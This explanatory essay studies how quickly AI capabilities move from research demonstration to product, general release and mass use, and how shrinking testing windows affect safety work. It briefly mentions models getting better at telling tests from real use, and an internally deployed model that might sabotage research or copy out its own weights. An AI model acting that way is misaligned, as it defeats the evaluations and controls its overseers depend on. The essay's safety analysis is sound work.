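# From Research Demonstration to Mass Use: How the Lag in AI Has Shrunk and What Time It Leaves for Safety Work

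## The steps from a research result to mass use

A new artificial intelligence (AI) ability usually reaches the public in steps. Researchers first show that the ability is possible. A company then trains a model that does it well, tests the model with its own staff, puts it on sale and waits for people to adopt it. The gaps between these steps last from days to years, and much safety work happens during them. Testers look for faults before a release, and legislators write rules while a product is still rare. If a gap gets shorter, the work done in it has to go faster, move to another point in the sequence, or stop.

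The models discussed here are general-purpose computer programs, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, that have learned from very large amounts of data to do many kinds of task. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of them at a given date. Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers (also called parameters) that determine how it turns an input into an output. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Outsiders can use a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, only through the developer's website or programming interface, where the developer can watch for misuse, fix faults or cut a user off. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, and that users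 can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's.

### Seven steps

A *research demonstration* is the first public evidence, in a paper or a demo, that an AI system can do a particular task. In July 2025, for example, an experimental model that OpenAI had not released to anyone solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

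The date on which a model *finished training* is less exact than it sounds. Developers first pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it learns broad knowledge from its data. They then alternate between adjusting and testing it until they are satisfied with the results. For safety purposes, the useful date is when a near-final version is ready to test.

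Most companies use a new model themselves before anyone else gets it. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-documented case. Staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April.

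Even then, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Releasing a model only to selected outside users is called *restricted access*, and it has several levels. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes gradual release, gated access and hosted access among a developer's options, and recommends matching the choice to the level of risk. *General release* is when any member of the public can use a model, free or paid.

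*Mass use* has to be defined by a number, such as one firm in ten or half of all adults. The last step is *matching by open-weight models*, when another developer publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. Distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", speeds this up. Bengio and colleagues note that it can spread advanced abilities even when the teacher's weights are not public.

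Models rarely go through all seven steps in order. Developers test, refine and use a model in the same weeks, and they keep refining it after release. When a developer publishes a model's weights with its paper, the research demonstration and general release happen on the same day. When a developer first shows an ability publicly by announcing a finished model, internal deployment has come before the research demonstration.

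A company may also skip general release and use a model only internally for its whole lifetime, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) observes. Some researchers expect this to become common for models that can do AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer on this point in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought that a company would train a strong model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Twenty opinions are thin evidence about what companies will do, and participants also named pressures against keeping models internal: the need for revenue, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting. But if the prediction comes true, public release dates will become a less reliable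 guide to when a capability first came into use.

### Four intervals

Safety work depends mainly on four periods in this sequence. The *product lag* runs from the research demonstration to the first product that outsiders can use. The *testing window* runs from the day a near-final model is ready to test until its general release. The *adoption lag* runs from the first product to use by a stated share of people or firms. The *replication lag* runs from when a closed model first shows a capability to when an open-weight model matches it.

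An invented case gives them numbers. Suppose that a company develops a closed model that finds security flaws in ordinary business software.

| Date | Event | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | The company publishes a paper in which its system finds such flaws | Research demonstration |
| 1 March 2025 | A near-final model is ready to test | Finished training |
| 3 March 2025 | The company's own programmers start to use it | Internal deployment |
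| 20 March 2025 | Twenty security firms get access | Restricted access |
| 1 May 2025 | Anyone can buy a subscription | General release |
| 1 January 2026 | Another developer publishes an open-weight model that is just as good at the task | Matching |
| 1 November 2026 | One firm in ten uses the product | Mass use |

If the subscription counts as the first product, the product lag is 14 months, the testing window two months and the adoption lag 18 months. The replication lag, counted from the paper, is 22 months, and in this case the open-weight model arrives before mass use does. Even these figures depend on which events are chosen to start and end each lag. Counting the trial with twenty security firms as the first product shortens the product lag to under 13 months. Starting the replication lag on the day of general release, when outsiders could first measure the closed model for themselves,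 shortens it from 22 months to eight.

If the company had moved general release one month earlier, to 1 April 2025, and every other date had stayed the same, the product lag would have fallen only from 14 months to 13, but the testing window would have halved. The adoption lag would have grown from 18 months to 19, because firms would still have reached the one-in-ten mark on the same day and the count would have started earlier. The replication lag, counted from the paper, would not have changed. Whether "the lag has shrunk" is true therefore depends on which interval the speaker means. Similarly, the fast spread of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, means that its adoption lag was short, but readers cannot infer from this how long OpenAI tested the model.

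Delaney and colleagues state that the internal-only period before release has shortened, citing roughly six months for GPT-4 and three weeks of safety testing by contractors for GPT-5. They explain in a footnote that the three weeks are the time for which METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models, had access to GPT-5, and that OpenAI may have tested it for longer internally. The six months cover the company's whole period of internal use and testing, while the three weeks cover only one outside tester's share of it. These figures therefore can't establish that the period has shortened, though it may well have.

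In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process differently, into invention (new AI methods), innovation (products built on them), adoption and diffusion. They argue that each stage has its own speed limits. Narayanan's slides of the same title use programming as an example. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, early adopters use it to make simple apps, and eventually software becomes extremely personalised. This scheme suits questions about the economy, but it has no separate place for testing, internal deployment or open-weight copies, where a good deal of safety work happens.

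The four intervals do not cover every delay either. In November 2026 Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) dismissed the wait as hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The wait delays one kind of internal deployment and need not change any of the four intervals.

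### The safety work that each interval holds

During the testing window before a model's release, developers and outside testers carry out *pre-deployment evaluations*, which are systematic tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. These include *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the faults. The developer then reports on the tests in a *system card*, a public document normally released with the model. By then, staff may have used the model for weeks. Partly for this reason, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should also disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of internally deployed models, in system cards and in private reports to regulators.

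How much a shorter testing window matters depends on which tests were planned. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses using basic methods, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. A longer window gives more assurance but requires more supervision by the company and may delay the release. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use, and they report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Even after longer testing, some faults will therefore appear only when people use the product.

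That work takes place during the adoption lag. While users are few, a developer can find and repair a fault before many people depend on the product, and governments can gather evidence about its effects. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves people exposed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that societies already need years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and may not do so any faster just because AI research speeds up.

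The product lag is a warning period in which researchers can work on safeguards and officials can build the capacity to test for the demonstrated capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security policy respond to demonstrated capabilities without waiting for widespread deployment, and that planners assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. The reasoning is that building test facilities too early wastes some money, but a dangerous capability that arrives before anyone can assess it may do far more damage.

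During the replication lag, the capability stays behind a developer's monitoring and access controls, and defenders can use the time to prepare before anyone can have it. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

The effect of a shorter interval on safety work depends on which safety tasks have relied on that interval and how each task is affected by having less time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the condition τ_AI < τ_response, where τ_AI is the typical time between important capability changes reaching deployment and τ_response is the time needed to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. The condition holds if, for example, changes arrive every three months and a response takes five months. People may still be safe in that case, because existing restrictions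 happen to cover the new behaviour or because the company holds the model back until new controls are ready. The outcome also depends on the size of each change.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He said companies must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that November, he proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI improves itself.

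Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades, because people and organisations change slowly even when the technology changes quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still held this view in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, while expecting capabilities to keep improving quickly.

These claims are largely about different intervals, so both could be true. Amodei is worried about the months before a release and between one model and the next, while Narayanan and Kapoor are discussing what happens after a product exists. They do disagree about where the danger arises. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates Narayanan and Kapoor's view, argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so there are many later points at which to intervene. Delaney and colleagues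 argue that even a model used only by its developer may have access to training systems, security controls and its own weights, and could sabotage research or copy itself out. Misuse can also begin before mass adoption. In the invented case above, a criminal group could buy a subscription on 1 May 2025, a year and a half before one firm in ten had done so, although how much harm the group could do would depend on practical obstacles outside the model.

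## From research result to first product

Ten AI cases from 2012 to 2025 have public dates for both the research result and the first product. The last two rows of the table add a product that its developer held back and one that took decades.

| Capability | Research demonstration | First product | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photos (AlexNet) | October 2012 | Google photo search, 23 May 2013 | 7 months |
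| Neural translation | September 2014 | Google Translate, 27 September 2016 | 24 months |
| Natural-sounding speech (WaveNet) | September 2016 | Google Assistant, 4 October 2017 | 13 months |
| Reading words in context (BERT) | October 2018 | Google Search, 25 October 2019 | 12 months |
| General text model (GPT-3) | May 2020 | Programming interface, 11 June 2020 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-3, counted to ChatGPT | May 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 30 months |
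| Images from text (latent diffusion) | December 2021 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 8 months |
| Video from text (Sora) | 15 February 2024 | Sora, 9 December 2024 | 10 months |
| Long reasoning (o1-preview) | 12 September 2024 | ChatGPT, same day | 0 |
| Stronger reasoning (o3) | 20 December 2024 | ChatGPT, 16 April 2025 | 4 months |
| Improved video (Sora 2) | 30 September 2025 | Invite-only app, same day | 0 |
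| Voice cloning (Voice Engine) | March 2024 | None a year later | Over 12 months |
| Driverless cars | 1987 | Paid rides near Phoenix, December 2018 | 31 years |

Google's launches are the easiest to put dates on. On 23 May 2013, Google let users search their own photos without labelling them first (Google, 2013). The feature relied on networks like AlexNet, a neural network (a program that learns its task from examples) that a University of Toronto team had used to win an image-recognition contest the previous October. Neural translation began with two papers in September 2014, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) and *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Two years later, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced its arrival in Google Translate. WaveNet, a speech model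 from Google's sister company DeepMind, took just over a year to go from research to Google Assistant, according to *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (van den Oord and Walters, 2017).

BERT's lag is harder to measure. The model interprets each word in light of the words before and after it, and *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results* (Abril, 2019) dates its use in Search to 25 October 2019. But Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before* mentions that the company had published BERT's code the year before, so outside programmers could already build question-answering systems with it. If published code counts as a product, the lag is about zero.

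The uncertainty is much larger for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced the model in May 2020. Two weeks later, OpenAI (2020) opened a programming interface (API) that let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. The API was in private beta for approved customers, and most people had no contact with the technology until ChatGPT, 30 months after the paper. Still, the API was a working product. By March 2021, more than 300 applications used it and it produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

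Stable Diffusion, which draws pictures from written descriptions, grew out of the method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The AI news site ActuIA reports that the start-up Stability AI announced access for about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022 and released the model to everyone on 22 August, only twelve days later, after more than 10,000 people had tried it in a beta test. The product lag was eight months. The programmer Willison (2022) pointed out in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that anyone with a good enough graphics card could download and run the model.

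OpenAI moved more slowly with Sora, its first video generator, which it previewed in February 2024. Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024) reported that day that the company planned no broad release soon because it was still working on misinformation, hateful content, bias and the labelling of generated videos. Meanwhile, red-teamers and some artists had access. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), the product ten months later had visible watermarks by default, hidden data marking each video's origin, blocks on sexual deepfakes, and limits on uploading pictures of people. It was also faster than the February version. Safety work was only part of the reason for the delay, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also cited the need for more computing capacity, according to the technology site KrASIA.

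OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, just as it was starting safety testing, and released it the following April. It did not preview Sora 2, which it announced together with an invite-only app, parental controls and default limits on how many videos teenagers could see per day. But the first Sora had already shown the public what video generators could do, so the zero lag in the table applies only to Sora 2's improvements over it.

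The lags don't shrink steadily. Google took less time to get from AlexNet to photo search than OpenAI took, eleven years later, to get from Sora's preview to its launch. The median lag is about 12 months for the four cases before 2020. For the six later cases, it is about two months if the interface counts as GPT-3's first product, and about six if ChatGPT does. Excluding the two later cases with no lag raises those medians to six and nine months. Ten hand-picked cases can't establish a precise trend, but they suggest that a two-year lag is unusual for recent AI software.

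### Held-back products and slow machines

OpenAI's Voice Engine could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company previewed it in March 2024 but declined to release it widely. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was concerned about misuse in an election year. New Hampshire voters had already received automated calls that year imitating President Joe Biden's voice. More than a year after the preview, the news site BGR found that OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine.

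Voice Engine was already good enough to sell. By OpenAI's account, it had powered a commercial text-to-speech service since November 2023, with six preset voices made from recordings of professional actors. The company restricted only custom voices, which it offered in a preview to a small group of trusted partners. The preview was partly meant to encourage institutions to stop using voices to verify identity. OpenAI was therefore using the product lag as safety planners hope, to give others time to prepare. However, Fortune noted that several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some of it to the public. OpenAI's restraint lengthened its own product lag but did not prevent people from buying the capability elsewhere.

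Driverless cars have been slow to reach the market for different reasons. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. In 2007, the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government race for driverless vehicles, persuaded many people that such cars might be practical. Brooks rode in one of Google's on a public highway in 2012. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began to charge passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, at first with a safety driver in the car. That was 31 years after the Munich car, 11 years after the race and six years after Brooks's ride.

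Brooks uses this history to argue that people confuse four processes that run at different speeds. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations. Hype can grow in months. Getting from a well-engineered product to mass adoption takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of deployment at scale. The main software example is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began in 1969. Commercial versions shipped 15 years later. Linux, a free system modelled on Unix, appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Adoption is slow even though software costs nothing to copy, because businesses have to reorganise their work around it and many prefer to see how others get on first.

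Most of this concerns adoption, so the short lags in the table do not refute it. But Brooks does address the first product in another essay, *Deployment at scale takes decades*. He advises readers to "just laugh" if the inventors of a barely working laboratory demo say it will change the world in two years. His evidence is the history of a method robots use to make maps. A moving robot's estimate of its own position drifts, but when the robot recognises a place it has visited before, it can correct the whole path it has recorded. Brooks and a French team both published this idea in 1985. A 1986 paper gave it a better mathematical basis, hundreds of people then spent twenty years improving the method, and it started to become practical after about thirty years.

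For software that runs behind an existing service, this pessimism was wrong. The original WaveNet needed too much computation for any consumer product, and neural translation was at first neither fast nor accurate enough for Google Translate. Both reached huge numbers of users within about two years. At launch, the new translation system handled every Chinese-to-English request in Google's apps, about 18 million a day. Nobody had to reorganise a business or install anything, because Google replaced the software behind a service people already used. Brooks's reason for software being slow to be adopted therefore didn't apply, though it applies much better to a firm that has to redesign a department around GPT-3 or its successors.

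Robot map-making is also software, yet it took about as long to become a product as driverless cars did. Both have to work in physical surroundings, where sensors are noisy, processors must be cheap and small enough to carry, and rare situations keep arising that didn't occur in the laboratory. A car company must also equip every vehicle, get permission to operate, and gather enough evidence of safety before it removes the driver, because mistakes in traffic can kill. Brooks reports that Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Warnings that AI has abolished the product lag should therefore exclude robots and vehicles until someone shows that their lag has shortened similarly.

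### How the choice of dates decides the trend

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), by the economists Esposito and Zhang, measures the time from a breakthrough to the first usable product in three technologies. By their count, electricity took about fourteen years, from Thomas Edison's lamp and first power station (1879–82) to the transmission line from Niagara Falls in 1896. Computing took six years, from the microprocessor in 1971 to the first mass-market personal computers in 1977. AI also took six, from AlexNet in 2012 to OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 in February 2019.

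They conclude that the lag has shortened, but in their figures the whole reduction happened between electricity and computing. The next interval, from first product to what they call a mass standard, barely changed between computing and AI. It was four years from the first mass-market computers to the IBM PC and 3.7 years from GPT-2 to ChatGPT.

GPT-2 is a questionable first product. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse (The Next Web, *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API*, 2020), and the company's first commercial product was the GPT-3 interface (Vanian, *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, 2020). AlexNet is an equally debatable starting point, because it recognised objects in pictures, and the text models descend more directly from the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017. The AI figures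 under other choices of starting point and first product are as follows.

| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, October 2012 | Google photo search, May 2013 | 7 months |
| AlexNet, October 2012 | GPT-2, February 2019 (the choice of Esposito and Zhang) | 6.3 years |
| AlexNet, October 2012 | GPT-3 interface, June 2020 | 7.7 years |
| Transformer, June 2017 | GPT-2, February 2019 | 1.7 years |
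| Transformer, June 2017 | BERT in Google Search, October 2019 | 2.3 years |
| Transformer, June 2017 | GPT-3 interface, June 2020 | 3 years |
| Transformer, June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5.4 years |
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | GPT-3 interface, June 2020 | 2 weeks |

AI's lag is half that of computing if measured from the Transformer to the GPT-3 interface, but longer than computing's if measured from AlexNet. The starting point could also be much earlier, since Brooks traces neural networks back to models of neurons from 1943 and 1960 and considers today's language models sixty years in the making.

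The lags for the older technologies also depend on the choice of end point. Edison's 1882 power station was a commercial business, so the lag for electricity could be three years instead of fourteen. Intel announced its first microprocessor in 1971 and sold it as a component that same year, so the lag for computing could be zero. If we measured every lag to the earliest commercial use, it would be three years for electricity, zero for computing and seven months for AI, with no clear trend.

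This hardly weakens Esposito and Zhang's main argument, which is about employment and counts time from the first product onwards. But three technologies with adjustable dates can't show whether the product lag has shrunk since the 1970s. Esposito and Zhang also treat AI as a single invention, but a safety team has to prepare for particular abilities, such as cloning a voice or finding software flaws. Each can reach customers within months, even if the field took decades to mature.

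### Why some products follow research sooner

The lag has shrunk partly because researchers now often work for companies that already have the customers and computers a product needs. Google's translation researchers could work with the Google Translate team and use chips that Google had designed for neural networks. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu and Schuster, 2016) was submitted on 26 September 2016, and the product launched the next day.

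The two years before that show what such a company has to do. The first network of 2014 had to hold a whole sentence in its internal state and translated long sentences poorly, according to Google's slides for the translation workshop IWSLT (2017). A second design, called attention, let the network draw on each word of the original as it wrote, so quality no longer depended on sentence length. Other researchers found ways to handle rare words. Le and Schuster report that the production system made 55 to 85 per cent fewer errors than the old one on several major language pairs.

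WaveNet was slow because it generated sound one sample at a time, 16,000 for each second of speech, and each sample depended on those before it. *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin, 2017) describes how DeepMind distilled the original network into a smaller "student" that could produce all the samples at once. The student was 1,000 times faster and took 50 milliseconds to make a second of speech, so the original would have needed about 50 seconds. Listeners rated the two equally natural. Two further teams did as much engineering again to fit the new network into the Google Assistant.

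The research doesn't have to happen inside the company. AlexNet came from a university and had the shortest lag of Google's four cases. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) reports that Google trained similar networks on its own systems, found that they doubled the average precision of other approaches it had tried, and bought the rights to the technology. Stable Diffusion also began in an academic research group, in Munich. In both cases, as in Google's others, a company had enough computing power to finish the job and a reason to do it quickly.

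Generality matters more for recent models. With earlier systems, engineers had to repeat part of the work for every new use. AlexNet recognized the contest's 1,000 categories, but many of them were not things people would search for in their holiday photos. Rosenberg's team drew up about 2,000 new categories, kept the 1,100 most precise, and trained on 5,000 images for each. Google Translate covered more than 10,000 language pairs, but its neural system launched with one.

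With GPT-3, a programmer could describe a task in words, add a few examples, and get usable results without further training. OpenAI could therefore sell a general "text in, text out" interface before it knew what customers would build. For many uses, the product lag became the time a developer needed to write the instructions and a simple program around them. This is convenient for customers but makes work harder for safety testers, who could previously test a system for a known use, such as translation. OpenAI said it could not anticipate all the consequences of the interface, and gave this as a reason for starting with a private beta.

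Cloud distribution removes another delay. The model runs on the company's computers, so customers need no special hardware and get each new version as soon as the company installs it. OpenAI could hardly have sold GPT-3 any other way, because few others could have afforded to run it. Cloud distribution also let OpenAI control how the model was used. Its staff reviewed each application's risks and intended users before it went live, and could cut off customers who used the model for harassment or spam. OpenAI gave this control as one reason for not publishing the weights.

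Safety work can continue after a product is released, even when the product lag is short. OpenAI did some of this work on GPT-3 in the months after the first customers arrived, an option that Stability AI largely gave up by making its model downloadable. Cloud delivery requires enough chips for all of a company's users, which can still delay a release by months, as it did with Sora.

### Late publication

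Some of the apparent shortening comes from companies publishing later, because the product lag starts with the first public evidence. Suppose a laboratory gets a method to work in January and starts selling it in December. The lag is nine months if the researchers publish in March but zero if they publish on launch day, even though the laboratory worked at the same speed.

o1-preview is the clearest example. It was the first of OpenAI's models to work through a problem at length before it answered. In a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the more advanced version still in development solved 83 per cent of the problems, against 13 per cent for the company's earlier model GPT-4o, according to OpenAI (2024). The company published these results, a research post called OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and the product itself all on 12 September 2024.

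The research behind o1-preview was much older. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* describes earlier OpenAI experiments in which a language model wrote 100 worked answers to a problem and a second model, a *verifier*, picked the best one. Together, two small models could do about as well as a single model 30 times larger. OpenAI published a further paper on this research in May 2023, sixteen months before o1-preview. In November 2023, *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) relayed a Reuters report about a secret OpenAI project named Q*. If Q* was a forerunner of o1, at least ten months passed between the internal result that alarmed some staff and the product's release. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that it was not "an overnight thing" and that much of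 the research over several years had failed.

The lag for o1-preview is zero by the usual definition, because the 2023 paper did not show an AI system doing what o1-preview could do. Counting that paper as a demonstration because it was a forerunner would make the lag longer. The zero figure does not measure how quickly OpenAI turned research into a product.

ChatGPT had a similar but shorter gap. OpenAI (2022) stated that the chatbot was based on a model that finished training in early 2022, so most of a year passed before the launch in November. Users could try the chatbot the day it was announced.

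Companies had published after launch before. DeepMind's paper on the faster WaveNet came out seven weeks after Google Assistant began using it, but the public had known about WaveNet for a year, and only the engineering was secret. OpenAI gave no public demonstration of o1-preview's finished ability before launching it. Companies still sometimes give early notice, as OpenAI did with o3 in 2024 and its mathematical olympiad model in 2025, and their practice seems to vary from one model to the next.

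When a developer delays publication, it can use the private months for safety testing, and so can anyone it chooses to include. OpenAI, for example, had begun to give the US and UK government AI safety institutes early access to a research version of o1. Independent researchers, legislators and the banks that might want to abandon voice passwords cannot start preparing until launch day. Planners who rely on a public demonstration for warning, as several preparedness proposals assume they can, would need another source of information about what companies have already built.

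### Demonstrations that lead nowhere

A list like the one above includes almost only technologies that succeeded, because a demonstration that never led to a product has no lag to measure. Brooks points to Hyperloop, a plan for trains in near-vacuum tubes, whose commercial developers have all shut down. Leaving out such projects makes the path from research to product seem quicker and more certain than it is. Products that do launch may not last either. OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026, less than 17 months after releasing it.

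Counting only finished products also makes recent lags look shorter than they are, because the slower products haven't appeared yet. Suppose researchers in a field demonstrate ten things every year, of which five always become products after one year and the other five after four. A list made at the end of 2026 would include all ten products from the 2018 demonstrations, with an average lag of two and a half years. It would include only the five quick products from the 2025 demonstrations, with an average lag of one year. The lag would seem to have fallen by more than half, even though it hadn't changed.

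Voice Engine is a real example of this. It has no release date, so no average can include it, even though a product that is still unreleased after a year is evidence of a longer lag. The start dates are also biased, because people usually begin with a successful product and trace it back to a paper, ignoring similar earlier papers that had less influence. Several of the dates here come from launch announcements, and companies have an incentive to present their work as fast. Rosenberg wrote proudly that Google had taken research from a university laboratory to launch in "a little over six months".

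A fairer study would list every demonstration considered notable in a given year, before its outcome was known, then follow each for the same number of years and count the failures. Doing this for 2016 and 2022, with four years of follow-up for each, would show whether more demonstrations now become products within a year. Until someone does this, the evidence for shorter product lags is strongest for software that companies deliver online, where the dates show shorter lags and the engineering helps explain them.

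## From first product to mass use

Once a product is on sale, people may take time to start using it, and some will use it much more than others. Economists therefore measure when a technology arrives separately from how much people use it afterwards. AI's spread looks much faster by one measure than by the other. Both measures matter for safety, because some harms grow with the number of users and others with how heavily people and organisations rely on a system.

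### Arrival and intensity of use

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization, trace the idea to the economist Zvi Griliches, who charted the spread of hybrid corn across the American Midwest in 1957. A few people with more skill or a taste for risk go first, most follow once the technology has proved itself, and the cautious come last. The share of potential adopters who have adopted by time *t* is

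Y(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here *K* is the share that eventually adopts, *b* is the speed of adoption, and *a* sets the curve's position in time. Adoption is fastest when half of the eventual adopters have joined, at t = −a/b. If K is 80 per cent, a is −4 and b is 0.5 a year, adoption is 1.4 per cent at the start, 40 per cent after eight years and about 70 per cent after twelve.

The formula counts only adopters, so an office with one telephone counts as much as an office with a hundred. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, instead model the quantity of a technology that a country uses, such as its telephone lines or its electricity output. If we leave out their adjustments for national income, general productivity growth and improvements in the technology, the curve is roughly

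ln(use) = I + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where τ is the year of invention, D is the number of years the technology took to reach the country, I is the intensity of use, and c is the same for every country. If D is ten years longer in one country than in another, its curve lies ten years further to the right, and it reaches every level of use ten years later. If I is lower, the whole curve is lower, and the country stays behind however long it has had the technology. Comin and Mestieri can tell late arrival from light use by the shape of the curve, because use grows steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens.

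Economists call D the *adoption lag*, but *arrival lag* is a clearer name, because D runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, put the average at 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries, and found that newer technologies arrived faster. Other estimates of the average are similar: 42 years for 25 technologies (Comin and Mestieri) and 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries (Fink and colleagues).

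These averages do not show the lag's long decline. Fink and colleagues estimate the arrival lag at 117 years for spinning spindles (invented in 1779), 51 for the telephone, 14 for personal computers (PCs), six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks. Some newer technologies still arrived slowly, with lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. The most recent figures make the decline look steeper than it was, because the data stop in 2023. 4G dates from 2009, so its measured lag could not exceed 14 years, and the average leaves out countries that were still waiting for it.

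Over two centuries, poor countries have caught up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies but have fallen further behind in how much they use them. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the average intensity of use outside the West is 47 per cent of the Western level, and that the gap is larger for recent technologies than for those of 200 years ago. By their calculation, differences in arrival and use account for 75 per cent of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Late arrival explains a large part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains it in the twentieth.

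Fink and colleagues found an exception in 4G, for which developing countries' intensity of use was 135 per cent of the level in advanced economies. But this figure is based on how many people live within reach of a 4G signal, which is a poor guide to how much they use their phones.

ChatGPT needed only a web browser, so it became available in most of the world with almost no lag. If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, countries and firms will differ mainly in how much they use it, which a count of users does not measure.

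### Counting AI's users

The most regular US figures come from a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) reports how many workers use generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) for their jobs. A companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, adds use outside work. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults of all ages. Esposito and Zhang report results from the US Census Bureau's survey of firms.

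| Source | Question | Who answered | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | Employed adults, 18–64 | 33% (August 2024) | 45% (May 2026) |
| Bick and colleagues | The same, plus use outside the job | All adults, 18–64 | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Whether they ever use an AI chatbot | All adults | 33% (August 2024, "ever used") | 49% (February 2026) |
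| Census Bureau, old question | Whether the firm uses AI to produce goods or services | Firms with employees | 3.7% (September 2023) | 10% (October 2025) |
| Census Bureau, new question | Whether the firm uses AI in any business function | Firms with employees | 17% (November 2025) | 24% (October 2026) |

The share of workers using AI dipped to 31 per cent in late 2024 and has since grown by about two to three points a quarter. Pew's total is lower than the tracker's partly because it includes people over 64, about three-quarters of whom never use a chatbot. Pew's growth is harder to interpret because its 2024 survey asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, while its 2026 survey asked whether they *ever use* one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would count as a user only in the earlier survey, so continuing use has probably grown by more than the 16 points in the table.

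The Census figures rose from 4 to 24 per cent in three years, but seven of those points appeared in a single month, when the Bureau widened its question. Firms also seem to be well behind their own employees in adopting AI, partly because anyone can open a chatbot at work without waiting for the employer's decision. Esposito and Zhang point out that firms were also slower than workers to adopt electricity and the PC.

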